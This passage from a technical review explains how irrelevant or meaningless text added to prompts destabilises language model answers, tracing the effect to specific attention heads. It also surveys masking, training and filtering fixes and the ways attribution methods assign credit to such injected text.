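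The subtraction probably removes too much. If a question's true change is −0.5, much larger in size than the noise, random error overstates the change about as often as it understates it. The average absolute value is then already close to 0.5, and subtracting a noise floor makes it too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the method as a correction for the floor, not as an unbiased estimate.

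They also checked the worst-tail results by using half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure how far those questions dropped. Bad luck in the first half does not carry over to the second. The measured drop was 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, and this method gave a higher figure than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. These figures are still conservative, because a ranking based on half the answers will miss some of the questions that truly dropped most.

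### Results for eight models

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted from the last three columns. The first four columns of numbers are for MMLU-Pro, and the last is for GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation | Worst-tail Degradation, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
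| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.4 loses only 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro overall, but its chance of answering correctly falls by an average of 26.2 points on the worst tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 has almost the same accuracy, but its average drop on the worst tenth is 10.0 points, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. GPT-5.5 is also steadier on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, though not on SimpleQA, where its drop on the worst tenth is 11.0 points, compared with 7.4 for GPT-5.4.

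Mistral Large 3 has the largest drop, 53.2 points on GPQA. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only the worst 19 of 190 questions. The drop before correction was 65.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.1 to 79.1. Even the low end of that interval is well above the model's noise floor of 12.1 points.

The gains and losses do not always cancel. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, an Instability of 4.6 and a mean change of −2.1 imply average losses of about 3.4 points and gains of about 1.3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA rose by 8.5 points when meaningless text came before the question, with gains of about 11 points and losses of about 2.5. Its Instability of 13.6 was the highest in the study, so high Instability alone is not evidence that irrelevant text makes a model worse.

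Zhang and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level where it could not be turned off. The figures therefore reflect the fastest and cheapest settings, which many applications use but which do not give the models' best performance. No later study seems to have applied the two metrics to newer models.

A low score can also come from having little accuracy to lose. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly, and its worst-tail drop there was 5.4 points, compared with 19.7 on MMLU-Pro. Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so its average loss over the whole exam cannot exceed 3.8 points. Even if all of that loss fell within the worst tenth of the questions, the drop there could be at most 3.8/0.10 = 38 points. On MMLU-Pro, the limit is 100 points. The difference in stability mostly disappears when each drop is measured against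 its limit, because GPT-4.1 lost about a seventh of the maximum on the exam and about a fifth on MMLU-Pro.

Because of this floor effect, comparing stability without also considering accuracy can be misleading, whether the comparison is between a weak model and a strong one or between one model's results on an easy test and a hard one.

### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that some questions are fragile for every model, as might happen if their wording were unclear. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. They also listed the 10% of questions that dropped most for each model. On average, the questions shared by two models' lists made up 9% of all the questions on either list, compared with about 5% for lists drawn at random.

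Noise can hide a real correlation between models, so each model's own changes were checked for repeatability. When each model's answers were split at random into two halves, the changes measured in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. With that repeatability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. The models really are unstable on different questions, so a list of fragile questions compiled with one model will be of little use for another.

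Ambiguity in the question, as judged by three other models, did not predict the changes in GPT-5.4's answers. The model's own uncertainty predicted them modestly. Its answers tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without added text, with a correlation of 0.21 when uncertainty and change were measured on separate sets of answers. But uncertainty did not predict whether a question would become easier or harder. A developer could sample each question several times to find those whose answers are likely to change, but would catch only some of them.

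### The kind and length of the added text

Pseudo-words are the most disruptive addition in some respects but not all. For GPT-5.4, a chat history of other questions from the same benchmark produced more Instability than random tokens, web pages or pseudo-words. Pseudo-words caused the largest worst-tail drop on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA. The changes caused by different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, far higher than the correlation between models.

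Ordinary text can also lower the average. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added text to eleven benchmarks covering reasoning, search, tool use and alignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the original questions, 70.8 with a random document and 62.5 with a random chat history. It averaged 48.0 with a passage that a model had written to resemble the question, but such a passage is closer to misleading than to irrelevant. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores, so a large drop on one or two benchmarks can lower them considerably. With a random chat history, Gemini's score on a set of retail customer-service tasks fell from 74.8 to 40.0, while its score on a mathematics competition fell only from 87.7 to 83.3.

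Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, which allows a rough comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, pseudo-words lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, random documents lowered it by 2.9 points and random chat histories by 12.3. The two studies used different prompts and metrics, but the gap suggests that the near-zero average changes with pseudo-words are a best case. An unrelated chat, unlike a string of pseudo-words, may lead the model to continue in the same manner.

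Adding just ten tokens of pseudo-words produced noticeable Instability and worst-tail drops. As the added text lengthened from 10 to 10,000 tokens, the worst-tail drop kept growing for GPT-5.4, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100 tokens.

Length also affected which questions changed. GPT-5.4's changes with 10 added tokens correlated at 0.59 with its changes at 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A test with a short addition can show that a model is unstable, but it will not identify the questions the model gets wrong when the same kind of text fills a long prompt.

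### More reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers greatly reduces this instability. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from off to low sharply reduced both of Zhang and colleagues' metrics on MMLU-Pro and brought the model close to GPT-5.5, using about 130 reasoning tokens on average. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, but asking it to think step by step lowered its Instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail drop from 19.7 to 6.4.

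One error shows why a little reasoning helps so much. GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from ten options. Both with and without the pseudo-words, it began by choosing 19, which is wrong. Without them, its explanation reached 20 and it corrected its choice. With them, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer. A model that must name an option first has to guess the result before doing the calculation, and irrelevant text can change that guess. A model that classified the errors labeled 62% of the new mistakes on MMLU-Pro as calculation errors.

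Reasoning helped less on SimpleQA, where nearly all the new errors were false facts. Thinking step by step only reduced GPT-4.1's worst-tail drop from 11.8 to 7.6 points. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail drop for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors on the affected questions, but it still sometimes solved a different problem from the one in the prompt or applied the wrong rule.

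With some distractors, longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Gema and colleagues wrote prompts that begin with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", continue with mathematical puzzles, and end with a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. o3's accuracy was more stable. Models often considered the simple answer in their reasoning and then returned to the puzzles, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

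The evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy varies in quality. In one version of the experiment, Gema and colleagues told the models how much to reason. In a second, they let each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the second version but did not fall this way in the first. A model that is already confused may write more, so the confusion could be causing the length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both versions, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the drop. Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer when distractors are present.

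These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because the added texts differ. A model can use extra reasoning to try to solve an added probability puzzle, but pseudo-words contain nothing to solve, so the extra reasoning goes into the question. When Gema and colleagues replaced the puzzles with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by at most two points.

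### Stages of training

Zhang and colleagues also measured when instability appears during training. They used OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from each stage. Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can read the probability of the correct option directly, so these measurements have no sampling noise. They tested the model on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, with 1,000 tokens of added text.

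Both metrics rose gradually during pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They rose sharply at the start of the next stage, which uses more selected data, and then settled at lower values. They rose again when the developers trained the model on example answers, and again with training on preferences between answers. The rise during pretraining may be partly a floor effect, since one early copy scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing among four options.

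Having more accuracy to lose does not explain the larger drops in the later stages. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy barely changes with this kind of post-training, from 72.5% to 73.8%, yet its worst-tail drop rises from 13.7 to 21.3 points. Gemma 4 12B's drop rises from 24.5 to 40.7 points, although its accuracy also improves by 20 points.

The choice of training data may matter too. Zhang and colleagues compared copies of OLMo 3 that started from the same point but were trained on different data. The worst-tail drop was 20.0 points for the copy trained on question-and-answer data and 16.1 points for the copy trained on mathematics, code and reasoning. There was only one copy of each, so the difference could be due to chance.

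Post-training can also change which questions are affected. For Gemma, the output changes measured before post-training had a correlation of only 0.01 with those measured after it. A developer who tests the base model for fragile questions would have to repeat the test on the post-trained model.

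## Why irrelevant text changes the computation, and what reduces the effect

Irrelevant text changes a model's computation in at least two ways. Its own words become more likely answers, and it can weaken the question's support for the right answer. Researchers have traced both effects to small groups of components in open-weight models, and they can undo part of the damage by blocking the input to those components. Training the model and filtering the prompt can also help, but the gains vary a lot between models.

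### The parts of the model that matter here

Most language models are transformers. For each token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers using attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head combines information from the current and earlier positions, using weights that always sum to one, and adds the result to the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time and can add facts associated with the token there.

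The next token depends on the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. After the final layer, the model turns that list into one score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. If ℓₜ is the logit of token *t*, its probability is

P(*t*) = exp(ℓₜ) / Σ exp(ℓᵤ)

where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in the vocabulary. If one token's logit falls by 1.1 and the others stay the same, its odds fall to exp(−1.1), or about a third of what they were.

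### Words in the prompt become more probable

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with and without added text in front. Words from the added text became more probable as the next word, whether the text was a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word. The researchers call this contextual entrainment.

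The added words usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and rose by a factor of 10 to 100, so many remained very unlikely answers. Entrainment should matter most when the added text contains a plausible answer, such as "Asia" before the question about Greece or an irrelevant number in an arithmetic problem.

Models also copy in a better-known way called induction. If "A B" appears earlier in the prompt and "A" appears again, the model tends to continue with "B". Entrainment occurs without this repeated cue. Niu and colleagues found that false statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning still affects the size of entrainment.

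Larger models copy false answers from the prompt less than smaller models do, but they copy random words more. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Cerebras-GPT models, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. When the prompt began with a false answer to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the false answer's logit rose by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A single random word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest, which multiplies the word's odds by about 2 and 7 respectively. A second family of models showed the same two trends. Both families date from 2023, so the trends may not extend to much larger or newer models.

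To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 36 heads for questions about capital cities. Without added text, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th on average among possible next tokens. The added text raised it to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th. They found different sets of heads for other kinds of question and took this as evidence that the heads are specific to each kind.

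Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more sharing across relations than that. They searched for heads using 19 kinds of relation, then measured how much of the right answer's lost lead over the distracting word returned when they switched off 80 heads. A score of 1 means the entire lost lead returned. Heads found on a mixture of relations scored 1.46 on average, and heads found on the exact relation scored 1.40. Heads that few searches found scored only 0.08.

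A score above 1 means that the model favors the right answer over the distracting word more than it did with no added text, which can be a fault. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added sentences to medical multiple-choice questions. For example, when "teardrop cells" was a wrong option, the added sentence said that a patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Switching off distraction-related heads in four models raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the right option, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models were avoiding whichever option the sentence brought up instead of ignoring the sentence.

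### Why copying is not enough

Entrainment does not explain most of what meaningless strings do. Take the question that asks for HIGH or LOW. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum over the vocabulary:

P(HIGH) / P(LOW) = exp(ℓ_HIGH − ℓ_LOW)

Boosting the fragments of "vorlek" lowers the probabilities of HIGH and LOW in equal proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If a nonsense string changes that ratio, or changes which of ten options a model chooses, it must have changed the logits of the options themselves. The pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues used also made some right answers more probable, which a boost to nonsense fragments couldn't do unless a fragment happened to match part of an answer. Such matches seem too rare to account for the results.

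### The intrusion pathway

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked how text that offers no answer can lower the logit of the correct answer. The paper is later than the one on model size and has the same lead author. The researchers sort added text into five classes, shown here with their example, the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is".

| Class | Text placed in front | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
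|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (gives a false answer) | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related (same question, another subject) | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant (a sentence on another topic) | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Random (an arbitrary word) | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

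The related sentence helps because it works as an example of the task. A longer irrelevant sentence about computers performing simulations lowered the logit by 2.3.

The average effects vary by model. Kukreja and colleagues analysed five open-weight base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 0.38 to 1.45 in four of them but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5 7B. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered the logit in all five, by 0.48 to 1.88.

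The MLPs at the position of "Germany" add associated facts much as they do without the sentence about computers, so that sentence does not disrupt what the model retrieves about Germany. MLPs also add related information to the irrelevant words, such as information about computers at the position of "Computers".

Some attention heads then copy the irrelevant words to the last position, where the model forms its answer. Kukreja and colleagues tested this by replacing the content at one source position with another word's while holding the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output moved towards the new word. But this copying does little harm to the right answer, since blocking eight copying heads from reading the irrelevant text changed the answer's logit by at most about 0.1.

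Some attention heads in the middle layers read possible answers, such as city names for a question about a capital. These heads also give little attention to irrelevant text. About 1% of their attention went to unrelated filler, compared with 19% to 27% to the right answer when the prompt stated it.

To find heads that do contribute to the loss, the paper gives each head *h* an intrusion score:

s(*h*) = average over prompts of a(*h*) × max(0, d₀(*h*) − d₁(*h*))

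Here a(*h*) is the share of the head's attention from the last position to the irrelevant text, and d₀(*h*) and d₁(*h*) are the head's direct support for the right answer without and with that text. If a head gives "Computers are useful" 0.3 of its attention and its support for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, it scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on that prompt. A head scores zero if it gives the irrelevant text no attention or if its support doesn't fall. The paper calls high-scoring heads intrusion heads.

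The score selects heads whose support for the right answer falls, so the source of the fall is more informative than the fall itself. Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into the part it reads from the irrelevant text and the part it reads from everywhere else. The part from the irrelevant text made that text's words more probable but barely reduced support for the right answer. Support fell mainly because the heads contributed less from the question, including the words "Germany" and "capital" and the last position. For twenty intrusion heads in GPT-2 XL, support fell by 2.95, of which only 0.04 came from the irrelevant text. The total fall was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B (0.06) and Mistral 7B (0.07).

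Since attention weights sum to one, any attention given to the irrelevant text about computers reduces the attention given to other tokens. In GPT-2 XL, some of it came from the question, but in Llama nearly all of it came from a marker at the start of the text, which contributes almost nothing to the answer. The irrelevant text has probably also changed the information that the heads read at the other positions.

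Other tests suggest that these heads cause part of the loss. With a short irrelevant sentence in the prompt, restoring the top twenty heads' outputs to what they were without the sentence recovered 93% of the lost logit in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Pythia 6.9B. It recovered only 24% in Llama and 18% in Mistral, so most of the loss in those two models comes from somewhere else. Restoring twenty random heads recovered less than 5%.

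This mechanism doesn't require the added text to contain a possible answer, so it could explain part of the effect of pseudo-words. That is still a guess, because the circuit analysis used real sentences and paragraphs. The mechanism also explains only losses, but pseudo-words produced gains too.

Intrusion heads seem to be distinct from entrainment heads. In Llama, none of the top 20 intrusion heads are among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. This is weak evidence, because chance would give an overlap of only 0.7 heads. Stronger evidence is that 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

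### Whether any part stays fixed

Irrelevant words might change some of a model's computation but leave a stable core. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a core by adding a single polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting word to the end of a question. They traced the internal features of three small models. They labelled as "core" the quarter of features whose activation varied least across the added words, and as "variant" the quarter that varied most.

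Activation changed in every group of features, by an average of 41% for core features, 122% for randomly chosen features and 202% for variant features. On easy science questions, core features were 32% to 42% less active than when no word was added, but only the drops for medium and strong insults were statistically significant.

The order of those averages follows from how the groups were defined. The features' influence on the answer is a fairer comparison because it wasn't used to sort them, and it differs much less between the groups, at 40% for core features and 49% for variant ones. The evidence for a separate, stable reasoning circuit is therefore weak. The most active features often matched the added word, such as a feature for "banana", which fits the finding that MLPs enrich irrelevant tokens.

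When Shimgekar and colleagues limited output to one token, adding a random word lowered accuracy in all seven models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 59.1% to 45.9%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

### Repairing the computation from inside

Kukreja and colleagues tried two fixes on four benchmarks: two of arithmetic problems, one of questions that require combining two passages, and one of biomedical questions.

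The first repair replaces the whole residual stream at the last position with the one from a run without the irrelevant text. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. It is useful only for research, because it needs a version of every prompt without the irrelevant text. The high figure is less surprising given that, in Llama, the replacement happens with only two of the 32 layers left to run, when the model has almost finished computing its answer. The result shows that the errors pass through the last position, but it gives little evidence about where they begin.

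The second repair blocks attention from the last position to the context in about ten intrusion heads, or 1% of all heads. That attention goes to the remaining positions instead. If a head gave the context a quarter of its attention, its other weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33. Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads once for each model on simple recall questions and reused them on every benchmark, with no clean run needed. The repair recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. However, the paper gives 63.3% for the biomedical questions in its summary and 45.3% in its breakdown. With the lower figure, the average would be about 52%.

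The gains from masking are uneven. With eight irrelevant paragraphs added to the two-passage questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With two irrelevant abstracts added to the biomedical questions, the mask made no difference in three of the four models. Masking the top twenty heads recovered only about 30% on average, probably because that larger set includes heads that attend to useful evidence.

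The user of the mask has to specify which part of the prompt is context, and the mask doesn't separate relevant context from irrelevant context. When Kukreja and colleagues put useful and irrelevant sentences into the same prompt and masked both, the right answer became less probable in three of the five models. The benchmark gains are also hard to explain from the circuit analysis. On the recall questions, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit in Llama by 1.45, and the ten-head mask raised it by only 0.009.

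The circuit analysis covers base models of up to 8 billion parameters on two simple tasks: recalling facts and working out which of two people received an object. Its findings may not carry over to large assistant models that reason before answering.

### Blocking one sentence at a time

A more selective repair blocks attention only to the irrelevant sentence. When this was done in every head on the medical questions from Hong and colleagues, accuracy was 64.4% if the added sentence pointed to a wrong option and 65.0% if it pointed to the right one. Both are close to the models' accuracy without the sentence.

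Outside an experiment, nobody labels the irrelevant sentence, so it has to be found. In the first of its two steps, EXCISE, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, blocks each sentence in turn and picks the one whose removal most reduces the model's preference for its current answer over the runner-up. Because this leave-one-out attribution tests one sentence at a time, it may miss two sentences that both steer the model towards the same wrong option.

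The chosen sentence could also describe a key symptom, so in the second step EXCISE compares the model's internal representation of the sentence with that of the rest of the case. It blocks the sentence only if the two are unusually dissimilar. When an added sentence had turned a right answer wrong, it was the most dissimilar sentence 78% to 93% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance.

The table compares EXCISE with two methods that work on the prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

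| Method | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Meerkat 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | 33.7 | 40.7 | 37.7 |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant text | 33.2 | 40.5 | 37.6 |
| Model rewrites the context first | 36.5 | 55.7 | 45.8 |
| EXCISE | 56.4 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| No irrelevant sentence in the question | 63.4 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

EXCISE lowers scores by 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions with nothing irrelevant in them. The test also suits EXCISE well, because Hong and colleagues selected the added sentences for how strongly they favored a wrong option and wrote them as jokes, metaphors or remarks about other people, which tend to stand out from a medical case. On an older set of distracting sentences, EXCISE raised scores by 5.0 to 10.7 points, and rewriting the context worked slightly better for Llama. A line such as "likes chocolate" may be harder to detect because it is about the patient.

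### Training and filtering

Developers who can't intervene directly in a model's internal computation can still change its training or its prompt to reduce the effect of irrelevant text. In 2024, Yoran and colleagues trained models on questions accompanied by irrelevant passages. They also proposed a filter, which Niu and colleagues describe as a separate language-inference model that removes irrelevant context from the prompt.

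Training a model on good answers to cluttered questions can make it perform worse. Lee and colleagues built a training set that mixes clean questions with questions surrounded by distracting text, some of them with a hint, and compared several ways of using it. The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B, averaged over their eleven benchmarks.

| Method | With a random document | With a random chat history |
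|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 |
| Training on example answers | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Rewarding correct answers | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Also rewarding the use of helpful information | about 45 | 40.8 |

The last method gives the model an extra reward when its reasoning picks out the helpful information from the noise. The paper reports an average of 55.5 for this method with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, which is the average used in the rest of the table, is about 45. The method is still the best of the five, but with a random chat history its average is less than two points higher than that of rewarding only correct answers. For a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewarding only correct answers lowered the average with a random chat history from 23.0 to 21.6, and adding the extra reward raised it to 26.5. Some of these gains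 may come from better general problem-solving rather than greater resistance to noise.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a more direct way to train for that resistance. The method makes several versions of each training example by adding up to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant passages, while keeping the target answer the same. A separate part of the prompt identifies the real instruction, so the model can learn to follow that marker regardless of the surrounding text.

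Filtering removes irrelevant text without changing the model, but it requires a way to decide what is irrelevant. A model's own judgment is unreliable. In an example from Hong and colleagues, Llama wrote in its reasoning that a parrot was a red herring, then used it as a clue. A filter that judges each detail separately may also delete a suppressor variable, such as a patient's age, which is needed to interpret a blood pressure reading.

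Even when filtering works, it may help mainly by shortening the prompt. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) compared removing the most distracting documents from very long prompts with removing documents at random. Both gave similar gains until the prompt had shrunk to about 47,000 tokens, by which point the targeted method had removed nearly all of the worst distractors. Most of the benefit up to then therefore came from the shorter prompt. A test of a filter needs a control that removes the same amount of text at random.

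## How much credit an irrelevant feature receives

An irrelevant line can change a model's computation without changing its answer, so it is hard to say how much credit the line deserves. If a profile scores 40 with or without "likes chocolate", zero credit seems right, and leave-one-out gives the line zero. Its Shapley value may still be well above zero. Neither figure is a mistake, because the two methods measure different things. This difference affects how to interpret several tests that use irrelevant text to check attribution methods.

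### Ways to calculate credit

*v*(S) is the score a model gives when only the features in the set S are present. The score can be a risk from 0 to 100, a probability or the logarithm of the odds.

Leave-one-out, the simplest form of occlusion, requires only the model's outputs and takes *n* + 1 runs for *n* features. The credits it assigns may not add up to the score. Naudot and colleagues give the example of two features that raise a score from 0 to 1 together but have no effect alone. Removing either one returns the score to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, and the total is twice the actual score.

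Gradient methods require access to the model's internal values. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient measures how steeply the score changes as those numbers change. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every token. But gradients describe only tiny changes around the actual prompt, so a feature that did much to raise the score can have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off.

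Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline *b*, often a prompt whose embeddings are all zeros, to the actual prompt *x*. For one number *xᵢ* in an embedding, the credit is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

where *f* is the score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the prompt. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. For a smooth function, the credits add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In practice the sum can miss. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found completeness unreliable in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. The model's choice of components can switch along the path, and holding that choice fixed substantially reduced the error.

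The Shapley value, like occlusion, requires only outputs, but from many more prompts. The formula given earlier, which averages over sets, is equivalent to an average over orders. Add the features one at a time in some order, record how much each changes the score when it arrives, and average over all *n*! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over orders [ *v*(features before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(features before *i*) ]

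An exact calculation for n features requires scoring all 2ⁿ subsets, which takes 1,024 prompts for ten features and more than a million for twenty.

### A game with one added feature

Suppose a prompt has one relevant feature, A, and an experimenter adds an irrelevant one, N. The score *v* is 0 with neither feature and 2 with A alone. N's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. N contributes *v*(A, N) − *v*(A) if A comes first and *v*(N) if N comes first. The table shows three possible effects of adding N.

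| Effect of N | *v*(N) | *v*(A, N) | Shapley value of N | Shapley value of A | Leave-one-out, N | Leave-one-out, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in any combination | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowers the score when A is present | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Raises the score only when A is absent | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

If N has no effect in any combination, it is a null player. It gets zero, and A keeps its full credit of 2.

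If N lowers the score from 2 to 1, the Shapley value splits the loss equally between N and A. N gets −0.5, and A's credit falls from 2 to 1.5 although nothing about A has changed. The credits have to add up to the new score of 1, so this fall is not a fault in the method.

Suppose that A is the diagnosis, N is the chocolate line, and N matters only when A is absent. Without a diagnosis, the model may treat any personal detail as weak evidence that there is a real patient to worry about, and raise the score a little. Once the diagnosis is there, adding N leaves the score at 2, so leave-one-out gives N zero. The Shapley value averages N's effects without and with A, so it gives N ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

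Gradient methods differ in the same way. The formula f = 2a + n − an reproduces this game, with *a* and *n* equal to 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The gradient for *n* is 1 − a, which is zero in the full prompt, so the plain gradient gives N zero credit, as leave-one-out does. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from the baseline, where *a* rises steadily from 0 to 1, so they give N a credit of 0.5, as the Shapley value does. A real model is much less regular, so the methods will rarely match this closely.

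A feature with a Shapley value of zero is not necessarily a null player. Mohammadi describes a hypothetical pair of edits, each of which raises a score by 2 when made alone and lowers it by 2 when the other is already in place. Both edits get a Shapley value of zero, even though each one changes the score.

### Tests that inject noise

A common test of an attribution method is to insert irrelevant text into a prompt and check that the text gets little credit. Its credit should be zero if it is a null player, meaning that adding it never changes the output, whichever other parts of the prompt are present. Text that leaves the full prompt's output unchanged might still change the output when other parts are removed, so its credit may not be zero. Expecting zero is wrong if the text changed the full prompt's output.

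Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) inserted random words at random places in instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Their method, TokenSHAP, removes tokens from the prompt and measures how similar each new response is to the original by comparing word frequencies. They subtracted the average importance of the inserted words from that of the real words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for Llama 3 when it was prompted with examples to rate the words' importance, and 0.017 for scores assigned at random.

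Random scores don't depend on whether a word is real or inserted, so their expected gap is zero. Their observed gap of 0.017 suggests that about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be chance. The design also doesn't check whether the inserted words changed the response. If they did, a faithful method should have given them credit, and a larger gap would be a worse result.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used passages that contain a distractor. In one, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions a terrifying dream about a grandmother, and ends with "I was staying in the capital", which the model should complete with "Tokyo". The method adds random noise to the embedding of one token at a time. To set the amount of noise, it finds the most that each token can take before the model's prediction changes, and uses the smallest of these amounts for every token. A token's credit is how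 much the probability of the original prediction falls when noise is added to that token.

In their chart, Noiser gives the most credit to words such as "Japan" and "capital" and little to the distractor, which they label the undesired part. The distractor is undesired because it doesn't help with the task, but it can still affect the model's output. Kukreja and colleagues found in several models that irrelevant sentences can lower the logit of a correct answer, and a faithful method would show such an effect as negative credit.

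Ghasemi Madani and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by masking parts of each token's embedding in proportion to its credit and recording how the prediction changed. On these passages Noiser averaged 5.07, occlusion 3.01 and integrated gradients 2.25, on a logarithmic scale where random scores would get 0. This is better evidence than the distractor chart, though a test that damages embeddings may favour Noiser because it assigns credit in a similar way.

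### The Noise Score

Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, tried to ensure that the injected text had no influence. Their method, FeatureSHAP, adapts TokenSHAP to larger features, such as a sentence of instructions or a block of code. They tested it on writing code from a description and describing existing code.

The injected feature was either a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, or a feature from another prompt in the same benchmark. A case counted only if the model's output matched character for character with and without the injected feature. The Noise Score is the injected feature's share of the total credit. The table gives the average score for code writing with a feature from another prompt. GPT-5-mini is a model that read the prompt and the output and assigned credit by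 its own judgment.

| Model | Cases kept | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
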